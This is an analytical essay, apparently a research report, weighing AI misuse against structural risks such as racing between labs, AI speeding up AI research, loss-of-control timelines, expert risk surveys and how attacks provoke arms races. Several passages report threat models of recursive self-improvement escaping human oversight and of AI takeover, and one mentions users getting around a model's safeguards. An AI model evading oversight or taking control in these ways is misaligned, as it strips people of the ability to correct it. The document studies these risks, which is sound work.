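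Revenue doesn't prove dependence, though, because a company can buy a lot of programming help and still be able to cancel the contract next month. The Singapore agenda lists doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a barrier to adoption. On balance, an estimate of "decades" now looks too slow for software companies but still quite plausible for hospitals and courts.

### How fast the labs are moving

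AI companies are the obvious exception to slow adoption, because they use their own products to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. AI wrote 80% of the company's code, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

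Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that individual researchers get only a bit more than twice as much done. The estimate appears in METR's *Notes*, a list of the group's less polished work.

A small METR team then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other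 companies' models.

Doubling overall progress probably takes much more than doubling the research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that AI assistance doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they wouldn't have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

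OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

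Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14% a year.

This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more useful. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The earlier rate was therefore unusually low, which makes the ratio large. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

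The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation that fits the dates well. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research released at once. A backlog of ordinary human work would produce the same sudden drop. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why the loss figures break their trend while two broader indexes of capability don't.

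Anthropic's jump may have a similar explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast that year, when it started training them to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If so, the jump that METR measured might be the same one-off gain, a year later.

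These objections are enough reason not to extrapolate from the sevenfold figure. They are weaker against the claim that AI speeds up AI research at all, since METR saw internal evidence. But much of that evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

### How ten years could shrink

Even if progress only holds steady at twice the old pace, what would have taken ten years would take five, or about seven if the true speed-up is 1.4 times.

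The speed-up might also reinforce itself, because better AI does more research and so produces better AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* whether this loop would accelerate or fade once AI does all the research. The answer depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Each doubling of quality makes research twice as fast, but later improvements take more research to find. In the simplest version, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take the following time:

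| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | about 4.4 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 3.3 years |

A modest change in r can therefore shorten a decade to four years or lengthen it to 25. Nobody knows the value of r for fully automated research, and it may fall as the easy gains run out.

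Eth and Davidson also consider limits that better software can't simply remove. Researchers need chips for experiments, and training a new model takes time. Suppose researchers spend half of each cycle thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the cycle still takes 55% as long as before, so the pace of progress less than doubles. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis as well.

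Faster research would speed up some kinds of competition much more than others. In a race between AI companies, each round consists of a new model and the rivals' response, and both come sooner when research speeds up. A race between economies also involves building power stations, retraining staff and passing laws, which automated research speeds up much less. So even if structural harm needs many rounds of competition, those rounds could get shorter.

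The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect an AI company less than they protect a hospital. The people who build a model can use it inside the company the same day, without waiting for customers to change their habits. The Singapore agenda by Bengio and colleagues warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that their staff may struggle to check whether the oversight works. People could therefore lose control of AI inside one company while most of the economy had barely adopted its products.

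### When people could lose control

Anthropic's June report describes how this might happen. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers don't want. If such models build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, the flaws could compound and become harder to understand until people lose control. Goldstein presents recursive self-improvement as a breakthrough perhaps two years away. Anthropic was more guarded in its introduction, writing that it is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that AI developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment remains.

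Forecasts became more alarming after METR's November report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that investigation, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds. She called this the naive extrapolation (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, before the two-year misuse horizon ends.

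Other estimates are slower. In February 2026, Kwa's simple model at METR projected that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032, beyond the two-year horizon but within the decade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Forecasts based on the extrapolations could easily be years too early.

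These dates are also for different events. AI could do nearly all AI research under close supervision, and a superintelligent system might follow instructions, so neither would necessarily mean loss of control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But anyone who expects loss of control to be about ten years away now needs a reason to think that automated research will stall.

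A loss of control inside one company would be an accident if better safeguards there would have prevented it, and structural if a competitor would have done the same thing in that company's place.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a social media post by David Dalrymple, who has run an AI safety programme at ARIA, a British research agency. Dalrymple puts an "irrecoverable loss-of-control event" one to five years away and human extinction, its worst consequence, ten to twenty years away. He names two causes, economic competition and "psychological parasitism", which presumably means AI systems that gain a hold over people's minds.

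Of the four dates, the loss of control is the point of no return and extinction is the harm. On Dalrymple's figures, they could be five to nineteen years apart. In between, people might still go to work, vote and grow richer, even though they could no longer prevent a disaster. A critic in 2032 could conclude that the warning had been wrong because no disaster had happened yet.

The distinction also changes how soon people need to act. An agreement between rival states that takes six years to negotiate and enforce would come too late even at the upper end of Dalrymple's one-to-five-year range, but a safeguard that a company can install in three months could still be in time.

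The ranges in Dalrymple's post aren't based on a model, so the post is mainly useful for the distinction it draws. It is much harder to judge whether a loss of control is irrecoverable than whether it has happened. People have regained power from armies, monopolies and dictators that once looked permanent, though none of these could think faster than the people opposing them.

### Pressure that already acts on the labs

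Competition may already be changing how AI companies behave, and their own rules provide some evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs models that could cause severe harm. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

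This clause looks like competitive pressure written into policy. If every company had one, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. But there is a reasonable case for it. Once a rival's model gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a refusal by OpenAI mostly sends people to the rival and protects few potential victims. Permission to weaken safeguards is also weaker evidence of structural harm than an actual reduction in them.

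Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral promise, in place since 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Kaplan told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. Theories of racing predict almost exactly this reasoning. Another explanation is that the company had learned since 2023 that testing for dangerous capabilities was murkier than expected, and that a pause by one careful developer might let less careful ones set the pace. Both explanations could be true, since a company under pressure has an incentive to find the second one convincing.

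Anthropic's revised policy still has thresholds, including one for when AI makes progress about twice as fast. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company in a race has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favor. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so an honest reader could also conclude that the twofold threshold hasn't quite been reached.

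Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of its most informative evidence, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may well have been good for safety, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up everyone, but they leave the public less able to judge how close the danger is. Competitive pressure doesn't determine every decision, since OpenAI published its loss figures even though they help competitors.

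Goldstein recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, presumably at some commercial cost. Yet Anthropic, which had described a slowdown as probably a good thing, was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic has explained that stopping is hard because whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

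Governments also add pressure. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

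On a structural reading, a state that wants military AI punished a supplier for keeping limits on it, and other suppliers will have noticed. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins at "super intelligence" wins, so the motive is easy to imagine. But the case can also be read as a dispute over who sets the rules for an army, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still want an elected government to do that rather than a private company. A clash between one administration and one company might also have more to do with politics and personalities than with any race. The Commerce Department's order in June that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models is even more ambiguous, because it restricted the spread of AI.

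Together these cases are decent evidence that competition and state power already affect safety decisions, but it is hard to tell from them how much harm has resulted, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without rivals.

### Which date is a decade away

Structural risk as a whole has already begun. AI companies are racing each other, have loosened some of their promises, and have begun to hand their own research to AI.

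The harm itself could well be ten or more years away if it consists of people slowly losing influence over the economy and the state. AI would have to be adopted in hospitals, ministries and courts, where Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limits on the speed of adoption is most convincing, and people would still have to lose most of their leverage before the worst effects arrived. This estimate doesn't apply to war, which can follow from a single decision, or to a loss of control inside an AI company. Either could happen within a few years.

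The point of no return is the least certain of the four. It must come before the harm, and could come years before if automated research keeps accelerating. It could also come well after 2036 if the acceleration is a one-off gain, or if organisations keep the skills and backups needed to reverse course. The loss curves and revenue figures cannot settle this because they measure how quickly people build and buy AI, not whether people could still stop using it.

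Preventive work has to start early enough to be finished by the point of no return. Work on an international agreement that takes six years to reach could wait until 2036 only if the point of no return were in 2042 or later.

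## What do experts say when asked to rate both kinds of risk?

One way to compare the two kinds of risk is to ask experts to rate both on the same scale. A count of cyberattacks and an estimate of how fast AI research is speeding up can't show which kind is larger, because they have no unit in common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports expert ratings of 24 risks on a shared scale. The panel rated misuse slightly higher than structural risk for the years up to 2030.

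### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

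The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the clearest case of misuse and two structural risks.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
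|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

The mean severity scores are almost useless for comparing these risks, and the chance of catastrophe is a better measure. The mean treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but "severe" harm can mean a few hundred deaths and "catastrophic" harm can mean human extinction, so two risks can have the same mean even when one is much more likely to kill millions.

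### Does misuse come out ahead?

Misuse leads narrowly in both scenarios. The gap of three to four percentage points under business as usual is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and some experts rated only one of weapons and competition. Another question avoids this difference in raters, because every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization came second with 23.5%, a difference of about nine people in a panel of 272.

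If misuse clearly dominated the next few years, a panel of specialists should have given it a much larger lead. The study is therefore moderate evidence against that claim, but it fits with misuse being only somewhat ahead.

The ratings can't show which risk comes first. Suppose an expert expects a 20% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, all of it before 2028, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe from racing, all of it after 2028. That expert would give both risks the same rating despite believing that the cyberattack risk comes first. The researchers considered a horizon of 10 to 15 years but decided that it would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful. That was reasonable for their purpose of setting priorities, but it means that nobody was asked about the second half of the decade.

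The categories also don't separate malicious use cleanly from structural risk. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes autonomous weapons built by governments as well as lone attackers with a chatbot, so some of its 21% may come from the arms races that other researchers call structural. The risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, was "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from misuse, misaligned AI and accidents. Counting even part of that figure as malicious use or as structural risk could erase the lead or double it.

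The last ratings also date from November 2025, so the panel did not know about the wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 or the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

### Why the risk from competition falls so far

Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. They estimated smaller relative reductions for weapons and cyberattacks (about 43%) and power centralization (about 39%). Taken at face value, these estimates make the race between AI developers the easiest of the three problems to fix, which is surprising because theorists have written so much about how hard it is to stop.

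The study offers three possible explanations for large falls: experts may think a risk is easier to reduce, work on it may already be under way, or it may have started high and had further to fall. The last doesn't explain this case, because competition started lowest of the three risks.

A more likely explanation is that the scenario already removes much of the problem. Better defences against hackers don't make the hackers less determined. But in a race, the danger comes from the companies and governments themselves, and in the scenario they make sensible efforts to reduce risk. If an expert takes this to mean that all the rivals make such efforts together, the race has already slowed.

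The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, because details such as a share of GDP might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist thought AI developers could fairly easily reduce the racing between them, for instance by founding a shared insurance company and policing one another through it, but was less certain about rivalry between countries. An expert thinking mainly of countries could have estimated a much smaller reduction in risk.

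Peter Slattery, one of the study's core authors, called competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. This raises the question of what harm a race does by itself. If racing leads a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, better safeguards on the model would prevent deaths from the weapon without stopping the race. Some experts may have counted those prevented deaths as a reduction in the risk from competition, and others as a reduction in the risk from weapons.

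MIT FutureTech's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists competition between companies or countries among the problems that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve. That is hard to reconcile with the 7%, unless the experts had stronger measures in mind.

### How literally to take the percentages

Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The list includes toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would mean about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. According to the study, the probabilities should not be combined this way because the risks are probably correlated. Still, 5% looks high for some of them, possibly because people who have to spread 100 points over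 five boxes put a few in the last box just because it is there.

The definition of a catastrophe was also loose. According to MIT FutureTech, experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a purely financial loss could count the same as a million deaths. One panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the catastrophic level, which they put at $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years. Anyone who read the question that way should have answered close to 100%, but the average was 21%, so others must have had something much worse in mind.

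The experts may also have been inclined to give high ratings. Many had chosen to work on AI risk, some had nominated themselves for the panel, and each rated the fields they knew best, where they may worry most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, do. Many of the panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, so the long author list is not independent support for the results. This overlap probably changed the numbers very little, because the panellists gave their ratings anonymously and a core team of five did the analysis.

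Forecasting tournaments give far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, partly because they use a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths. In one of them, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar, but their forecasts predate ChatGPT.

A newer survey allows a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly questions a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them when an AI-driven event would first kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report, gives the median expert's answer as a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of it happening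 by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031.

The institute's panel gave about 16% to any AI event that kills 50 people, while the Delphi panel gave 21% to a single category of AI risk with a threshold of a million deaths. The financial threshold was the same in both surveys. Some of the gap arises because the Delphi study also counted intangible harms, and some because it used means while the institute used medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 9.9% but the median is 1%. Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile, and the Delphi percentages are safer to read as a rough ranking than as probabilities.

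### Surveys with more than one date

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing the sequence. In August and September 2025, more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, universities, governments and other organisations rated how severe 33 global risks would be over two years and over ten. These are the ranks of the risks that bear on AI:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
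|---|---|---|
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15 | 11 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |

The rankings only partly support the idea that misuse comes first. In its favour, cyber risk drops a little over the longer period, and the harmful effects of AI rise further than any other risk on the list. But biological weapons, the other half of the usual case for early misuse, also move up. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use sanctions, trade and supply chains as weapons, falls from first place to nineteenth, although rivalry between states is supposed to be the long-term problem.

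Ranks can also mislead. Cyber insecurity fell two places only because respondents expected other risks to grow faster. According to the World Economic Forum, geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk they expected to become less severe. The Forum gives two possible reasons for AI's low rank over two years. Respondents may think its harms are still distant, or they may have counted them under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. Only the first reason supports the sequence. When asked which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, the same respondents ranked AI eighth, one place above cyber insecurity. Most of them are not AI specialists, and "adverse outcomes of AI" could mean many things, from job losses to loss of control.

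The Forecasting Research Institute used actual probabilities and several dates. It asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
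| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In both rows, most of the risk falls after 2030, mainly because that period covers more years. With rapid progress, the added risk is about 0.2 percentage points a year both before 2030 and in the two decades after it, so the experts don't seem to expect a few safe years followed by a dangerous period. These figures combine misuse, accidents and loss of control. They may leave out some structural harm, since a war that began because of an AI race might not count as "directly caused by AI".

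The same survey also asked forecasters how a smaller disaster, the one with 50 deaths, would come about. They most often chose cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This counts against the claim that misuse dominates early on, because one of the two leading routes needs no attacker. But the institute reports the routes for the whole period up to 2050, so the results don't show whether attacks are the more likely route in 2028 and infrastructure failures in 2045.

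For cybercrime, experts forecast losses for several years. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031. The growth slows, but losses keep rising, so these experts don't expect defenders to reduce ordinary cybercrime within five years.

The closest structural question covered only one date, 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by then. This forecast is about a number of countries, so it shares no common unit with the cybercrime figures, which are in dollars. The institute's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also used one date. It asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the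 chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

### What a better survey would ask

To test whether experts see misuse as the greater risk at first and structural causes as the greater risk later, a survey would need to ask the same people how likely each is to cause a catastrophe by three or more dates, such as the end of 2028, 2031 and 2036. It would use one definition of catastrophe, preferably a number of deaths, and state whether a slow build-up of harm counts or only a single event. Someone who answered 2%, 4% and 6% for misuse and 0.5%, 3% and 9% for structural causes would be agreeing with that order, while someone who gave the misuse figures for both would be rejecting it.

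Sorting catastrophes by intent would separate malicious use from structural risk, but it would hide how competition between developers contributes to attacks. The survey should therefore also ask experts how much each risk would fall if developers no longer feared being overtaken and everything else stayed the same. Their answers would separate the effect of competition from the effect of safeguards, which the Delphi scenarios combined.

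Experts would need to estimate when it will be too late to prevent a harm, as well as when the harm will occur. Someone who expects the worst structural harm in 2045, but the last chance to prevent it in 2031, would seem unconcerned in a survey that covers only deaths by 2036.

The wording would need careful testing. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers found an error in how it had presented a question about what other forecasters would predict. Asking the same panel again each year would also help. The institute has begun to do this in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which repeats a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society. If the expected date of structural harm moved a year closer every six months, that would be worth knowing even if the date itself was wrong.

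Finally, the survey should include some questions that can be settled soon, so that the researchers can give more weight to people who forecast well. For example, it could ask what total the FBI will report for cybercrime losses in 2026. There are fewer such questions about structural risk, but the survey could ask how many leading AI companies will loosen a published safety commitment within a year, or how many large hospitals will still be able to manage their staffing without AI in 2028.

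## How does each kind of risk make the other worse?

Misuse and structural risk affect each other, so asking which is larger wrongly treats them as independent. Competition can put dangerous tools in the hands of attackers, and a serious attack can push governments toward surveillance, secrecy and an AI race.

### How competition helps attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a chain of events in which a company in a race spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone uses the model to cause harm. If risks are sorted by intent, this counts as misuse, but it might never have happened without the race.

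Something similar has already happened with hacking tools. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Windows and reportedly kept it secret for years to spy on foreign targets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. A month later the malware WannaCry, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the tool to spread and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Another piece of malware, NotPetya, used it too. Microsoft had released a fix before the leak, so installing it promptly would also have prevented much of the damage.

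Competition shortens testing as well. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies want to launch fast, so any test they must finish before a release "could easily turn out to be rushed". *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example from 2022 and 2023, when language models that could write malware spread widely before anyone had good countermeasures. Drug companies also compete fiercely, but they seldom cut corners on safety like this because regulators won't approve an untested drug and harmed patients can sue. Competition may therefore do little to help attackers where the law sets a minimum safety standard for every company.

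Competition also makes governments reluctant to set rules for AI developers. In the weeks before June 2026, President Trump delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI releases. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Patchy rules are a particular problem for misuse, because if an agreement covers nine developers out of ten, attackers may just switch to the tenth.

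Rivalry gives countries a reason to encourage open-weight models too. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes how China's open models are spreading through countries that find closed ones expensive and hard to adapt. It warns that the United States will lose influence if it doesn't keep up. This is a reasonable argument for openness, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that when capable models spread, more developers can do advanced AI research, which makes a coordinated pause harder. One open release can therefore increase the risk of misuse and make the race harder to stop.

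### What governments do after a scare

Governments may not wait for an attack before they restrict AI. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, but about 50 organisations, including the NSA, had access to it (The Decoder, *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). The White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). Officials feared hackers and also thought that Anthropic was short of computing power.

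In June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards. Three days later Amazon warned officials that users could get around the safeguards. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, Axios reported, and imposed export controls that led the company to take them offline entirely. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

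The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so it does little to show that fear of misuse concentrates power permanently. But the government acted on a single warning, and a real attack would give it stronger grounds to act and more public support. The Stimson Center notes that the clash followed the dispute over military use of Claude, and that officials can use the same controls to make AI safer or to punish a company that defies them.

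Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. The NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans who weren't suspected of anything. Congress ended that programme only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it. If AI systems did the work of such a programme, there might be nobody to reveal it. Boaz Barak, the Harvard and OpenAI computer scientist who wrote the Windows on Theory essay, worries about government AI systems that would go after political opponents without leaking secrets or resigning in protest.

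An attack can also start a war that structural causes had already made likely. In June 1914 a gunman in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting. Alliances and mobilisation plans had turned a deliberate murder into a world war. Similarly, the terrorist attack in Barak's imagined disaster is not itself catastrophic and leads to war only through the secret race that follows.

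Yet attacks sometimes bring rivals together. Seventeen days after September 11, the UN Security Council unanimously required every country to make financing terrorism a crime. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States and Russia, which backed opposite sides in Syria's civil war, agreed within a month on a plan to destroy the country's chemical weapons. Ships carried away the last of the declared stockpile in June 2014. But the plan didn't fully work, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack in 2017.

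In both cases the great powers agreed to restrain someone else. An AI-assisted attack by terrorists might similarly persuade Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which would require far less sacrifice than slowing their own AI development. Countries did limit their own industries under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, but nobody has a harmless substitute for powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that alternatives to those chemicals existed and that developing countries got financial help.

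Whether an attack leads to cooperation or to a race probably depends on whom governments blame. Cooperation is plausible if investigators quickly trace the attack to a small group that both countries fear, but if each government suspects the other, both have a reason to race. The risk of a race is especially high after a cyberattack, because investigators can take months to identify the culprit and may never convince everyone.

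### Risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% in a year of peace and 1% in a year of great-power war. If rivalry over AI raises the yearly chance of such a war from 1% to 3%, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 0.109% to 0.127%, or by about a sixth, even though AI plays no direct part in the catastrophe.

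Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, draw a diagram of such indirect routes for AI that already exists or is close to being built. AI is on the left and the sources of existential risk, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, are on the right. In between are the things that AI changes: relations among states, companies and citizens, along with cybersecurity and social media. Coloured arrows mark the different causes:

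- Malicious use leads straight from AI to biological risk, through engineered pathogens. It also leads to social media, through disinformation campaigns.
- An arms race leads from relations between states to advanced AI that nobody has made safe. It also diverts money and attention from other dangers.
- Great-power war leads from relations between states to nuclear and biological weapons.

Biological risk can come from both misuse and structural causes. A malicious person might make a pathogen with AI's help, or a frightened government might restart a bioweapons programme. A single forecast of "biological risk" can include both.

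Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged that cyberattacks contribute to existential risk only by worsening relations between states. If that is still true, hacking does its worst damage by increasing structural risk, even though it makes up half of the usual case for prioritizing misuse.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that tension between states deserves particular attention because it affects five of their six sources of risk. But as they acknowledge, counting effects is a crude method, since one strong effect can outweigh five weak ones. They also describe only how AI could lead to catastrophe, leaving out the reverse effect, in which a biological attack worsens relations between states and so speeds up an arms race.

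### Slow damage and a sudden trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

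If we sort risks by intent, these deaths count as misuse, because someone meant to cause the blackout. But a healthier society might have endured a terrible few months after the same attack and then made repairs. The attack becomes a catastrophe because structural damage had built up for more than a decade, so the date of the attack is a poor guide to when the danger arose.

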